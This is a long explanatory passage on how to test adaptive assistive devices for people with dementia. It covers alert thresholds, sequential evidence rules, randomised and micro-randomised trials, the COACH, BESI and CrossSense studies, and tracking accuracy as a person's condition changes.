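The severity ratings in a hazard table are a starting point, but the formula requires the ratio of C_miss to C_false. A tester can get it by asking, "How many needless reminders would you put up with to catch one forgotten pan?" Someone who answers *N* is treating C_miss as *N* times C_false, so their threshold is 1 / (1 + *N*). If the mother answers 9 and the daughter 50, their thresholds are 10% and about 2%. Averaging the two answers would hide the disagreement. It may help to consider kitchen reminders and phone messages separately, since a reminder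 mainly burdens the mother and a message mainly burdens the daughter.

People answer such questions better when they can see what a threshold means for an ordinary week. Testers can show them by running the system silently and counting the reminders each threshold would have produced. *Remote Monitoring of Physiology in People Living With Dementia* reports such counts for alerts based on home measurements such as blood pressure. A lenient rule would have produced a median of 0.233 alerts per person per day, or about one every four days, and a stricter rule 0.066, or about one every 15 days. Under the lenient rule, individual rates ranged from zero to 1.33 alerts a day.

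Care partners' answers vary too. In *Acceptability of Wearable Digital Devices for Remote Continuous Mobility Monitoring*, a 76-year-old woman who supported someone with Parkinson's disease said an oversensitive device would make her more anxious. Another carer did not want an alert every ten minutes and preferred to look up trends when he chose. In *Caregiver Responses to Remote Activity Monitor Alerts of Persons With Dementia*, Zmora, Finlay and colleagues (2019) followed 62 caregivers and found that the number of alerts fell over the first six months. A threshold the family chose in the first week may therefore need to be reviewed later.

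### Waiting for more evidence

A system in doubt can wait and collect more data. Alavi and Williamson found that, when a program identifies which voice a listener is attending to, its accuracy after *T* seconds follows

accuracy = Φ(κ√*T*).

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives 50% at 0 and 95% at 1.645. κ measures how informative the recording is per unit of time. Evidence grows in proportion to *T* and noise only to √*T*, so their ratio grows as √*T*, and doubling it takes four times as long.

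With κ at 0.24, close to the value for the KU Leuven recordings, accuracy is about 70% after 5 seconds and 86% after 20. Reaching 95% takes (1.645 / 0.24)², or 47 seconds. Across the EEG datasets, it took between 7 and 170 seconds. The 7-second result came from an easier task with a single talker, in which the program only had to match the EEG to the right stretch of speech. With two competing talkers, the best result after 20 seconds was 93.3%. A hearing aid this slow would often amplify the right voice only after the conversation had moved on.

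A sequential rule saves time by deciding as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The program adds up the calibrated log-odds from successive one-second windows and stops when the total passes a limit in either direction. With a limit of 2, or 88% confidence, it reached 86.6% accuracy on the KU Leuven recordings in an average of 10.9 seconds. A fixed wait of the same length gave 78.8%, and the formula implies that a fixed wait would need about 21 seconds to match the sequential rule. Across the two-talker datasets, the sequential rule was 5.3 to 7.9 percentage points more accurate than a fixed wait at equal average time. The drawback is that the delay is unpredictable, and one in ten decisions on the KU Leuven recordings took 22 seconds or more.

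Adding up the log-odds from overlapping windows counts the same data more than once. To correct for this, Alavi and Williamson multiply each value by the step between windows divided by the window's length. The kitchen device uses four-second windows with a two-second step, so each value is halved.

The listeners in these recordings kept attending to the same talker throughout a trial, but in daily life the state may end while the system is still collecting evidence. Waiting a minute before mentioning the hob usually does little harm, but a word hint is useless after ten seconds, so a word-hint system has to accept more errors or offer no hint.

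### Abstaining, asking and graded prompts

The tool built by Bafaloukou and colleagues gives a green result when the probability is below about 32%, a red result when it is above 78%, and an amber result, meaning no decision, in between. Excluding the amber weeks raised sensitivity from 71% to 76% and specificity from 75% to 90%.

The improvement holds for the weeks rated red or green, but somebody still has to deal with the amber ones. The rules for choosing the cut-offs required at least 15% of weeks to be red and 25% green, which allows up to 60% to be amber. If 40 of 100 agitated weeks were amber, a sensitivity of 76% on the other 60 would mean red alerts for only about 46 of the 100. A tester should therefore report how often a system abstains and what share of all episodes led to an alert. When a kitchen speaker abstains, it stays silent, so an undecided window in which the woman has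 lost track counts as a miss.

Asking the person can settle the doubt at once, but it interrupts them again. Suppose an unneeded word hint has a penalty of 1 and a missed one has a penalty of 2. If the system picks the better of acting and staying silent, its expected penalty is at most 0.67, which occurs when there is a 33% probability that the person needs the hint. A question is worth asking only if its own penalty is below that. "Do you need a word?" interrupts a conversation about as much as the hint would, a penalty of about 1, so the system should offer the hint or stay quiet.

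Asking is much more useful before a drastic action. Suppose the kitchen system can cut the power to the hob. Score the harm of doing so needlessly as 20, because it ruins dinner, and the harm of failing to do so when the pan is forgotten as 50. If the system cannot ask, it should cut the power when the probability that the pan is forgotten exceeds 20 / 70, or 29%. If a question has a harm of 1 and the answer is reliable, asking does less expected harm than staying silent when that probability is above 2%, and less than cutting the power when it is below 95%. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026) also recommends that requests for clarification reflect both the uncertainty and the consequences, but warns that frequent confirmation can interrupt the task.

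The answer may not be reliable, however. *Effect of a grace period on false alarm rates* studied smartwatches that detect cardiac arrest and give the wearer time to cancel before calling for help. This design is sensible because someone in cardiac arrest can't tap the screen, so a missing answer is strong evidence that the alarm is real. A missing answer is weaker evidence when the person has dementia, because they may not have realized that the voice was addressing them. The study's volunteers were also between 20 and 64 years old, and the researchers paid a bonus to those who cancelled alarms fastest.

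Testers should count the questions a system asks as well as its false alarms. *From Seeing to Acting* (2026) recommends measuring the burden of confirmation, how often people override the system, and alert fatigue. A system that gives one false alarm a day but asks 30 questions may be harder to live with than one that gives three false alarms and asks no questions.

Graded prompts are a compromise. A small light by the hob bothers the woman less than a voice does, so it can have a lower threshold, and a spoken prompt can follow if the pan is still on a minute later. But this delays the stronger prompt for anyone who needs it. People with severe dementia may not understand the light, in which case the early steps only confuse them.

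Planning models can weigh all these options together. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a model of a situation in which the system can't observe the true state directly. The designer lists the possible states, actions and observations, estimates how each action changes the state and how likely each observation is in each state, and assigns a cost to every outcome. After an action *a* and an observation *o*, the system updates its probabilities:

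new probability of *s′* ∝ P(*o* | *s′*, *a*) × Σ P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) × old probability of *s*,

where the sum runs over all earlier states *s*, and the system rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the woman has forgotten the pan, and that a minute without movement in the kitchen is three times as likely if she has. If her state doesn't change, one quiet minute raises the probability to 25%, and a second raises it to 50%. At each point, the model compares cutting the power with asking or waiting, including the information each option is expected to provide. The threshold formula accounts for only the current decision.

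This approach needs many estimates, most of which nobody has measured in people with dementia. COACH, the handwashing system, used a POMDP and still gave many needless soap prompts. A threshold is easier to check, because a family can see it, ask for a different one and count what changes.

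## Testing whether the adaptive response helps

Even a device that detects confusion perfectly may not help, because the person may ignore or misunderstand its prompt, or may have been about to do the step anyway. In the COACH handwashing study, Mihailidis and colleagues counted 147 correct prompts, but participants completed only 30 steps in response to a prompt.

The benefit of a prompt is the difference between what happens after it and what would have happened without it. A tester can observe only one of these outcomes at a given moment and has to estimate the other from different moments or different people.

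### The same help without the adaptation

A trial that compares an adaptive system with no system at all cannot separate the benefit of adapting from the benefit of plain reminders, which can help a little on their own. *Effects of the Digital App “Support, Monitoring and Reminder Technology”* reports an 18-month randomised trial of 1,078 people with mild cognitive impairment in Spain and Sweden, which tested a tablet app that gave reminders about medicines and appointments. Those with the app scored 0.75 points higher on a quality-of-life scale that runs from 13 to 52 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 1.42), but they did not take their medicines significantly more reliably.

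A fair comparison for the kitchen device therefore uses the same speaker, voice and wording, and changes only what triggers the prompts. If the adaptive device speaks 14 times in one home in a week, the comparison device speaks 14 times in another home, at random points while someone is making a drink. Its prompts should still name the correct next step, because otherwise the trial would test both the detection of confusion and the tracking of steps.

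If the maker claims that the device talks less, the tester should compare it with a device that announces every step, rather than one that gives the same number of prompts. The tester should then find out whether people manage as well with fewer prompts.

The robot trial that Yan and colleagues are planning shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of adaptation. They will randomly assign 126 people with mild cognitive impairment to adaptive training with the robot or to ordinary computer training. Both groups will train three times a week for 24 weeks. The computer group will have no adaptation, but also no robot, conversation or personal encouragement, and Yan and colleagues say they are testing all of these features together. A third group, in which the same robot chatted with people and encouraged them but followed a fixed schedule of difficulty, would show what adaptation adds.

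### How prompts spoil the data

Once a system starts to help, its records become misleading. Suppose the woman loses track 100 times, and the device prompts her every time. She would have recovered without help 60 times, and the prompt helps her recover in 30 of the other 40. The log shows 90 finished drinks out of 100, but only 30 of them were finished because of the prompt.

A marketing department might report a 90% success rate, although the prompts were responsible for only 30 of the 90 finished drinks. An engineer could make a worse mistake by retraining the detector on the log and labelling a spell "needed help" only when the drink was left unfinished. The data would then contain 10 such spells instead of 40, and the retrained detector would learn that a long pause with a fork in the hand usually ends well, so it would prompt less often. More effective prompts make this error larger,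 because fewer of the spells that needed help end with an unfinished drink.

Recordings from silent running don't have this problem, so they are worth keeping. Once the device starts prompting, the only remedy is to withhold some prompts at random. Withholding one in five gives 20 unprompted spells, of which about 8 will end with an unfinished drink, close to the true rate of 40%.

Forecasts are even harder to score. BESI, the agitation-alert system, sent some care partners an "Upcoming Agitation" message. If a wife receives it, turns off the television and sees no agitation, she may have prevented an episode, or the alert may have been false.

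### Randomised trials and crossovers

In an ordinary randomised trial of the kitchen device, the tester would install the same equipment in every home, record for a few weeks with the speaker off, and then randomly assign each home to state-triggered or random-time prompts. After perhaps twelve weeks, someone who didn't know which home had which version would score muted videos of people making drinks.

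Such trials need a lot of people. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, the number in each group is about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*².

Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation requires 63 people per group, the size of the groups in Yan and colleagues' trial. But the difference between two kinds of help is likely to be smaller than the difference between help and none. Detecting a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation would require 251 per group.

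A crossover trial needs fewer because each home tries both versions, in random order. The total number of people is about

2 × (1 − *r*) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²,

where *r* is the correlation between the same person's scores in the two periods. With *r* at 0.7 and *d* at 0.5, about 19 people are enough, compared with 126.

The saving depends on the first period not affecting the second, an effect called carry-over. A woman who spends a month with random-time prompts may learn that the voice is usually wrong, and go on ignoring it when the adaptive version takes over. A week without prompts between the periods may reduce carry-over, but people can remember an irritating voice for longer than that. Her dementia may also worsen between the periods, but randomizing which version each person gets first balances the decline across the two versions on average.

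### COACH and the single-case design

A single-case design repeats the comparison several times within one person. Mihailidis and colleagues used it for COACH in 2008 because they had trouble recruiting enough people and the participants' health varied a lot. They planned four phases of ten handwashes each, with COACH off, on, off and on again. If the device works, performance should improve, fall back and improve again.

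COACH helped the five participants with moderate dementia. They completed an average of 4.4 of the five steps without human help when it was off and 4.9 when it was on. Interactions with the caregiver fell from 1.7 to 0.6 per wash. (The paper reports a 60% reduction in its abstract and 66% in its results section; the individual averages imply 61%.) One man accounted for more than half of the reduction, going from 4.1 interactions to 1.3, while two women needed almost no help even with COACH off. The sixth participant, who had severe dementia, went from completing 0.4 steps without human help to 1.3, but needed the caregiver just as often with COACH on.

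Some of this improvement may have come from the caregiver leaving the room rather than from COACH. When COACH was off, she stayed with the participant and gave any help she felt was necessary. When it was on, she waited in the corridor unless COACH called her or she was worried. This matters because people can't complete a step by themselves if a helper speaks first. She followed the same off-on-off-on pattern as the device, so repeating the phases can't separate the effect of her absence from the effect of COACH.

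Judging by the counts of prompts, this seems to matter. Across 20 washes each, the six participants' averages imply about 65 more independent steps with COACH than without it, but people completed only 30 steps in response to a prompt. Even if COACH caused all 30, more than half of the gain is unexplained. Prompts may have helped in ways the rater did not record, for instance by reminding people that they were washing their hands. Ten washes with the caregiver in the corridor and COACH switched off would have helped to show how much of the gain came from COACH.

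The study also had no phase with badly timed or fixed prompts, so it can't show whether COACH's elaborate estimate of the person's state was worth having. It is still evidence that some people with moderate dementia can wash their hands with a machine in the room instead of a person, which was a notable result in 2008.

### Randomising every moment

A micro-randomised trial tests this more directly. *Reminder Strategies to Improve Meal-Logging Adherence*, a protocol from October 2026, describes the basic idea. An ordinary trial randomises each person once, whereas this one randomly picks one of three types of reminder at every mealtime and checks whether the person logs a meal within two hours. For the kitchen device, with 30 people, 60 days and three moments a day, the procedure could be:

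1. Choose the moments without using the detector, for example one minute into each of the day's first three drinks.
2. Check that the moment is eligible. The person must be alone, with nothing hot or sharp involved and no prompt in the last ten minutes.
3. Let the software choose a prompt or silence with equal probability, and record the choice along with the detector's inference.
4. Score from video whether the person does the next correct step within 60 seconds.

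If every moment is eligible, this gives 30 × 60 × 3 = 5,400 randomisations, about 2,700 with a prompt and 2,700 without. If a fifth of the moments are ineligible, 4,320 remain.

The result is an estimate of the *causal excursion effect*. With a yes-or-no outcome, this is

P(next step done, if prompted now) − P(next step done, if not prompted now),

averaged over all eligible moments, with earlier prompts left as the trial happened to deliver them. The "excursion" is a departure from the schedule at one moment. *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026), which randomised psychotherapy students among four kinds of review after each practice session, describes such effects as immediate and marginal. "Marginal" here means averaged over people and their different histories. *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome*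 (2026) covers the calculation of sample sizes for yes-or-no outcomes.

The table gives invented results for the 5,400 moments.

| The detector's inference | Moments | Next step done without a prompt | Next step done with a prompt | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lost track | 1,800 | 30% | 48% | +18 points |
| On track | 3,600 | 60% | 66% | +6 points |
| All moments | 5,400 | 50% | 60% | +10 points |

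The bottom row shows that prompts help, and the difference between the first two rows shows how much the detector adds. A prompt produces 0.18 extra steps when the detector indicates that the person has lost track, but only 0.10 at a random moment. Over 60 days, one prompt a day would produce about 11 extra steps with the detector and 6 without it. A single trial thus compares equal numbers of adaptive and random prompts. If both of the first two rows had shown +10 points, the detector would have added nothing, however accurate it was.

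All those randomisations come from only 30 people. If every moment were independent, the average effect of 10 points would have a standard error of about 1.3 points. But if the true effect varies between people with a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error is √(15² / 30 + 1.3²), or about 3 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 4 to 16. Adding people would narrow the interval much more than adding days.

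### Carry-over and prompts that cannot be withheld

Carry-over affects these trials too. A miss by COACH often spoiled the rest of the wash, and withholding a prompt to add coffee might likewise spoil every later step. The tester should therefore randomise only once per drink and score the finished drink as well as the next step.

If the benefit falls from 15 points in the first 20 days to 5 in the last 20, people may be learning to ignore the voice. The estimate also applies only to roughly the amount of prompting in the trial, which here averages 1.5 prompts a day. People could tire much faster of a product that speaks ten times a day. *Distal Causal Excursion Effects* (2025) extends the method to longer-term outcomes. A tester would need this extension to find out whether two months of prompts change how well someone manages at the end.

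A tester can withhold a prompt only when the worst likely result is minor, such as unstirred coffee. When the result could be a pan left on the hob or a second dose of medicine, the device should always give the prompt, and the tester should leave those cases out of the randomisation. The tester can still study dangerous situations by comparing two wordings of an immediate warning, or by staging the situation in a test flat with a hob that doesn't heat up. For harmless steps, delaying the prompt by 20 seconds is gentler than withholding it. If the woman often picks up the spoon during the delay, many of the immediate prompts were unnecessary.

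The prompts with the strongest justification are also the ones whose benefit is hardest to measure at home.

### Adaptive trials of 2025 and 2026

There seems to be no published micro-randomised trial of state-triggered help in people with cognitive impairment. In the closest example, *Developing and Testing a Brief Mindfulness Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention to Reduce Stress*, Kor, Tsang and colleagues (2026) gave 120 family caregivers of people with dementia in Hong Kong an app that prompted short mindfulness exercises. In the last week of the 18-day programme, the app randomly chose one of three ways to time each prompt: a fixed model trained on earlier users, a model continually updated from the caregiver's own responses, or random timing. The models were used to find moments when the caregiver would start an exercise within ten minutes.

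This comparison is almost ideal, but it may be biased against random timing. If a model found no suitable moment within 30 minutes, the app sent the prompt anyway and recorded it under random timing. The random group therefore included prompts sent at moments the models had rejected. Counting each prompt under the method the app originally chose would avoid this bias.

Kor and colleagues emphasise before-and-after comparisons, which don't use the randomisation. Caregivers reported significantly less stress, depression and burden after the 18 days than before, but there was no group without the app to compare them with. The study also admitted only people with raised stress, some of whom would probably have felt better by then anyway.

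Other studies in people with cognitive impairment are at an earlier stage or test something different. *Toward a Smartphone-Based and Conversational Agent–Delivered Just-in-Time Adaptive Holistic Lifestyle Intervention* (2025) was a two-week study of whether older adults with cognitive decline would respond to an app that started conversations about healthy habits. *Effect of Dual-Task Training on Cognitive Function in Community-Dwelling Older Adults* (Yu, Bian and colleagues, 2025) was a sequential multiple assignment randomised trial in people with mild cognitive impairment. Researchers using this design randomise people again at a later stage, often according to how they responded to the first treatment. The design is suited to deciding which training to try next, but not to deciding whether a system should speak in the next ten seconds.

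Yan and colleagues planned to recruit from September 2026 to September 2027 and to finish in June 2028. UC Davis Health's *Clinical trial tests AI-assisted medication device for older adults with memory loss* (2026) announced a trial to test whether a home device can help people with cognitive impairment take their medicines as prescribed. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Memesto Wearable Device for Persons With Dementia* describes a wearable that senses rising agitation, alerts caregivers and plays a calming voice. A 12-week proof-of-concept study in residential care, also listed by ClinicalTrials.Veeva, tested whether the wearable reduces agitation. A calming voice might soothe people at any time of day, so the obvious comparison would be to play the same recordings at random times.

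### BESI's alerts at home

In BESI's 60-day home trials, six care partners received the alerts on a smartwatch during the second 30 days. According to *Dementia Caregiver Experiences and Recommendations*, the number of agitation events fell, possibly because of the alerts.

The evidence that the alerts reduced agitation is weak. They always came in the second month, so anything else that changed over time could have caused the drop. Care partners also had to record agitation on a tablet, which one of them called a nuisance. If they grew tired of this and recorded fewer episodes, recorded agitation would have dropped even if actual agitation had not. Most of the ten care partners interviewed afterwards hadn't noticed any change in how often agitation occurred. Switching the alerts on and off in random weeks would have been a much better test, even with only six homes.

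The interviews are also unreliable evidence of how people felt about the alerts. They took place between 253 and 1,076 days after the equipment had been in the home. Seven of the ten care partners said the alerts had been no problem, but only six of the ten had been in the phase that sent them. The one clear complaint was that the alerts came late. Three care partners said the system's suggestions for calming the person were no help, two hardly remembered them and one found them helpful. Many still liked the idea of a timely warning, which is a reason to build a better version but little evidence about how well this one worked.

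The question about alerts didn't distinguish between correct and false ones, so the answers can't show how care partners felt about false alarms. It's also debatable which alerts count as false. *Behavioral and Environmental Sensing and Intervention for Dementia Caregiver Empowerment (BESI)* (2024), the report of the home pilot, uses a definition of agitation that excludes activity explained by a person's needs. By that definition, an alert set off by the father's painful hip would be false, but his daughter would surely want it.

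### CrossSense and the Longitude Prize

The CrossSense glasses won the Longitude Prize on Dementia in March 2026. In a preliminary test at the University of Sussex with 23 pairs of people with dementia and their carers, people correctly named 46% of household items without the glasses and 82% with them, according to Big Issue.

That large improvement shows that the glasses work as an aid. But they supply the answer, because the app adds written words and voice reminders to connect objects with their names, according to Join Dementia Research. The test therefore shows that people with dementia can notice and use a label while wearing the device, which is useful to know because some might have found it confusing. Paper labels on the kettle and the milk might have produced a similar score and would cost much less.

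The 36-point gain also can't be credited to adaptation. Nesta's *AI smart glasses companion announced as winner* says the AI adapts to the user's needs as their dementia progresses. To test whether this helps, researchers would have to give some people the full product and others the same glasses with unchanging labels and prompts, then follow both groups long enough for their needs to change. They should also measure whether people can make tea, since someone may name a kettle correctly and still forget to switch it on.

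Harris (2026), in *University of Sussex scientist part of the winning team*, adds that the team observed improvements in some users' memory and visual-spatial understanding. Alzheimer's Society's *£1m Longitude Prize awarded to AI smart glasses companion* goes further, saying that the stimulation helps slow cognitive decline in early dementia. Improvements in "some users" are weak evidence of slower decline. If a team gives 23 people several tests twice, some scores will rise by chance or with practice. To show slower decline, the team would have to test people with the glasses off and compare them with people who never had them.

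De Poli and colleagues, from the London School of Economics, evaluated all five finalists independently for the judges. In July 2026, four months after the award, they still considered it an open question how such products work in real conditions. They point out that even a carefully designed product assumes a certain level of digital skill and cognitive ability, or continuing support from relatives or professionals. They also ask whether the benefits last, and whether care homes and local authorities can fit the technology into their purchasing and daily routines. CrossSense is due to go on sale in early 2027, so its first buyers may have to decide whether to buy it before anyone has answered these questions.

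### Choosing the outcomes

The tester should choose one main outcome before the trial, because outcomes often move in different directions. HealthDay describes a trial of WeCareAdvisor, an app that gives caregivers strategies for managing difficult behaviour. The behaviour became no less frequent or severe, but the caregivers felt less distressed. Whether that result is a success depends on whether the aim is to support caregivers or to reduce agitation.

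"Tasks done alone" needs a definition. COACH's raters counted machine-prompted steps as independent, which is reasonable if the aim is to relieve the caregiver, but a tester interested in what the person can do should also count the steps completed without any prompt. Some of COACH's figures are hard to reconcile even with the raters' own definition. For example, the woman who used the soap only when a human told her to still scored a perfect five independent steps per wash with COACH on.

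The main outcome in the trial protocol *The TECH@HOME study, a technological intervention to reduce caregiver burden* is how much time the main caregiver spends on informal care. Time is a better measure than the number of interactions because, with COACH, the caregiver interacted less with most participants but spent the time watching from the corridor. A fair total also includes time spent charging the wristband, answering false alerts and filling in agitation reports.

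Researchers should measure distress with an observer as well as a questionnaire, because someone with dementia may have forgotten by the evening that a voice upset them at breakfast. The observer should count visible signs of distress, such as shouting at the speaker or abandoning the drink, in both versions of the trial. An adaptive version that adds half a step per drink but doubles these incidents may not be worth having.

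Which version works better can depend on the person's own goals. A woman might say that she wants to make coffee for her sister without anyone telling her what to do. Before the trial, she and the tester can agree on what would count as worse than now, as expected, and better than expected. They can then score the result on that scale. A spoken prompt during her sister's visit would count against the device, even if the coffee turned out well.

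## Measuring accuracy while the person's condition changes

Over a twelve-week trial, a participant with dementia can change so much that she is effectively a different user. Her dementia may worsen, an infection may leave her confused for ten days, or a new medication may make her drowsy. Any of these can raise or lower the device's measured accuracy, even if its software stays the same.

### Four patterns of change

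| Pattern | Common causes | Time scale | What it does to a test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fluctuation | Dementia with Lewy bodies, delirium, fatigue | Minutes to days | The score depends on which days the tester records |
| Decline | Dementia | Months to years | An old result no longer describes the person |
| Recovery | The period after a stroke or brain injury | Weeks to months | The state becomes rarer, so more of the alarms are false |
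| Sudden change | An infection, a new drug | Hours to days | The person's usual pattern stops being a guide |

Cognition typically fluctuates in dementia with Lewy bodies, which is named after clumps of protein in brain cells. The consensus report *Diagnosis and management of dementia with Lewy bodies* describes episodes of incoherent speech, variable attention and staring into space. Delirium, an acute disturbance of attention and awareness, also fluctuates over the course of a day.

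Suppose the kitchen device catches 90% of the woman's confused spells on good days, when she has two a day, and 60% on bad days, when she has ten. Its sensitivity is 79% over nine good days and one bad day, but 65% over five of each. If her family cancels the tester's visits on bad days, the tester will report 90%.

As a person's condition declines, a device's positive predictive value can rise even though the device misses more of their confusion. The kitchen device has a positive predictive value of 30% when the woman has lost track in 5% of windows. If that share rises to 20% over a year, and her slower movements reduce the device's sensitivity from 80% to 60%, its positive predictive value doubles to 60%. Yet it now misses 40% of the windows in which she has lost track, up from 20%. Recovery can lower the positive predictive value of a device that works as well as before. If the share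 falls from 5% to 1% and nothing else changes, the kitchen device's positive predictive value drops to 7%.

Sudden change is hard to test at all, because a few months of recordings from a few homes may not include a single infection.

### Scales for fluctuation

Clinicians have four main scales for fluctuating cognition, which the review *Clinical outcome measures in dementia with Lewy bodies trials* compares.

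| Scale | Method | Main limitation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clinician Assessment of Fluctuation | An experienced clinician asks someone who knows the person about the past month | Raters agree almost perfectly on severe fluctuation, but only fairly on whether there is any |
| One Day Fluctuation Assessment Scale | Seven items about the past 24 hours | Some items, such as falls, are not specific to Lewy body dementia |
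| Mayo Fluctuations Scale | 19 questions about the past month, or a four-question version | The four-question version detects fluctuation but does not grade it |
| Dementia Cognitive Fluctuation Scale | 17 questions | It takes a long time |

In *The Dementia Cognitive Fluctuation Scale, a New Psychometric Test for Clinicians*, Lee, McKeith and colleagues tested the 17 questions on 121 people with four kinds of dementia and 32 people without it. Only four questions separated the groups well: one about marked differences in functioning during the day, and three about sleepiness or altered consciousness. Their sensitivity was about 80% and their specificity between 74% and 79%. Reliability was 0.82 on retesting and 0.81 between raters. In *Progression of Clinical Features in Lewy Body Dementia Can Be Detected*, the average score on a short version rose by 1.3 points in six months, but nobody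 has established how large a change matters to patients or care partners.

These scales can help a tester recruit people whose cognition fluctuates, but like the agitation scales, they cover too long a period to label a single moment. The Clinician Assessment of Fluctuation is a particularly poor match for the kitchen device. The clinician multiplies a score for how often episodes occur by a score for how long they last. Episodes that last only seconds score zero for duration, so a woman who loses track for a few seconds every day gets a severity score of zero.

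*Dynamic, state-dependent characteristics of cognitive fluctuations in Lewy body dementia* used that scale instead of the one-day scale because a single day can miss fluctuations. For a device test, the one-day period is an advantage, since a care partner's answers each evening would give every day its own label. A simpler option is the diary in *Testing the EQ-HWB-9 with seven-day versus today recall periods in dementia*, in which caregivers rated each of 14 days as better than, worse than or about the same as the day before. A tester should also have caregivers compare each day with the person's usual days, because a bad day that follows a worse one would otherwise be recorded only as "better".

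Attention tests on a computer can check for changes in cognition without relying on a care partner's memory. People whose cognition fluctuates tend to have more variable reaction times, and this variability correlates with the clinical scales. A test lasting a minute or two can still miss a change that takes hours, so the tester would have to repeat it through the day.

High retest reliability isn't always desirable when a person's condition changes between tests. The Italian validation of the *Confusion Assessment Protocol*, a scale for confusion after brain injury, reports a kappa of 0.76 between two raters on the same day, but only 0.45 for one rater on different days. Some of the disagreement between days probably arose because the patients had changed.

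### Telling change from noise

Two scores from the same person usually differ even when nothing has happened between them. The *intraclass correlation coefficient* (ICC) is a common measure of a test's reliability between people. If a test has a standard deviation of 10 points and an ICC of 0.8, then

standard error of measurement = 10 × √(1 − 0.8) = 4.5 points.

The first and second scores both contain this error, so the difference between them has a standard error of √2 × 4.5, or 6.3 points. The *reliable change index* is the observed change divided by 6.3. In people who haven't changed, the index is above 1.96 or below −1.96 only 5% of the time, so a tester should treat a change as real only if it exceeds 1.96 × 6.3, or about 12 points.

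In *Test-retest reliability and minimal detectable change of the Cognitive Abilities Screening Instrument*, Chiu, Yip and colleagues (2019) tested 52 people with dementia twice, two weeks apart. The total score had an excellent intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.97, yet a person's score had to move by 11.6 points out of 100 to count as a real change. The threshold was this high because the participants ranged from very mild to severe dementia. Their scores had a standard deviation of 23.8, so even the 3% of variance due to measurement error was large for one person's score. The attention questions had an ICC of 0.67 and a threshold of 3.4 points out of 8.

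Practice also affects scores. If comparable people gain 3 points from taking a test again, someone whose score stays the same has done 3 points worse than expected, and the tester should subtract the 3 points before calculating the index. Scores can also fall on the second test. Chiu and colleagues' participants scored 5.1 out of 10 on mental arithmetic the first time and 3.7 two weeks later, although their condition was stable. The researchers suggest that some felt they were sitting an exam and that this affected their scores.

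A threshold calculated from a group can be badly wrong for someone whose condition fluctuates. Suppose a man with Lewy body dementia has a stable average, but his daily scores vary around it with a standard deviation of 8. The difference between two of his scores has a standard deviation of 11.3, so the 12-point rule would count more than a quarter of pairs as a "real" change. Averaging four tests at each date would halve the noise, provided they fall on different days, because four tests in one afternoon may all fall within the same bad spell.

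The same calculation works for sensor data. To judge whether the woman has slowed down, a tester can use recordings from a few weeks when her condition was stable to measure how much her pace normally varies.

### The baseline dilemma

Many home systems compare a person with their own *baseline*, and the designer has to decide when to update it. Suppose the woman takes five minutes to make coffee and slows down by 1% a week, and her system alerts her daughter when she is 20% slower than her baseline.

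If the baseline is her first week, the alert comes after about 19 weeks, because 1.01¹⁹ is 1.21. Suppose instead that the system resets the baseline every four weeks to the average of the previous four. She is never more than about 6% slower than that average, so the alert never comes. After a year she takes 8 minutes and 23 seconds to make coffee, and the system still classifies that as normal for her.

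A fixed baseline fails in other ways. If the kitchen device treats pauses that are unusually long compared with her baseline as confusion, most of her pauses will count as confusion by the end of the year, and the speaker will prompt her through every drink. A baseline from the first weeks after a stroke can hide a relapse. Someone who took ten minutes then and later recovered to six could slow to nine because of an infection and still look better than their baseline.

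Detecting a sudden change in someone's condition calls for a short baseline. *Passive Smart Home Monitoring for Delirium-Relevant Anomaly Detection* (Mou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared each day in the TIHM home data with the ten days before it, looking for unusual combinations of agitation, sleep, movement between rooms, vital signs and likely urinary infection. Only 13 of the 56 participants had enough data. Of the 492 test days, one detection method flagged 77 and another flagged 78, but only 29 days were flagged by both. Those 29 days are 23% of all the days flagged by either method, and the overlap would be about 9% if each method had flagged days at random.

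The study doesn't report accuracy because nobody had recorded which participants had delirium. Mou and colleagues also set the thresholds so that each method would flag about 15% of all days, so the number of flagged days can't be used to estimate how common delirium was. They argue that the flagged days often came in clusters, as delirium does, but a bad cold or a week with visitors could also produce clusters. Another weakness is that after ten days of delirium, a ten-day baseline consists entirely of days with delirium.

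The easiest of the three main remedies is to keep two baselines, a recent one for inferring the woman's state today and a fixed one for detecting decline. This resolves the conflict in the coffee example, but it doesn't show whether she has slowed down because of decline or for another reason, such as a new kettle.

A clinical anchor, meaning a scheduled assessment that doesn't use the sensors, can help with that. If she is 20% slower and her test scores have also dropped by more than the reliable change threshold, decline is a likely explanation, and the clinician can approve a new baseline. But Chiu and colleagues' thresholds show that an anchor confirms only large changes, so an unchanged score doesn't prove that she is stable.

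The third remedy is to give the test result an expiry date. This is crude, but it is the only one of the three that works when nobody has noticed a change. If earlier tests showed that sensitivity starts at 80% and falls by two points a month, and the family will accept no less than 70%, the result expires after five months. The right date will differ between people. *Longitudinal study of care needs and behavioural changes*, which covers 141 people with dementia over three years, found groups with distinct patterns of decline.

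### Testing forward in time

To find out how fast a detector goes out of date, a tester has to use the recordings in the order in which they happened:

1. Build the detector from each person's first eight weeks. Use only those weeks to set the baseline, fill in missing values and choose the action threshold.
2. Score it on weeks 9 to 12.
3. Add weeks 9 to 12 to the training data, rebuild the detector and score it on weeks 13 to 16. Repeat until the recordings run out.
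4. Score the original eight-week detector on every later block too.
5. Report each block separately, by stage of illness and by good and bad days, with the number of episodes in each group.

The invented results below show why step 4 is worth the trouble.

| Weeks tested | Sensitivity, original detector | Sensitivity, rebuilt every four weeks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9–12 | 80% | 80% |
| 13–16 | 76% | 79% |
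| 17–20 | 71% | 80% |
| 21–24 | 65% | 78% |

The original detector loses about five points of accuracy a month, and rebuilding it prevents nearly all of the loss. But rebuilding requires new labels every four weeks, so the maker has to say who will provide them. If accuracy had fallen in both columns, the signals would probably have become less informative, and more rebuilding wouldn't help.

A claim about new users also needs a person-independent version of this test.

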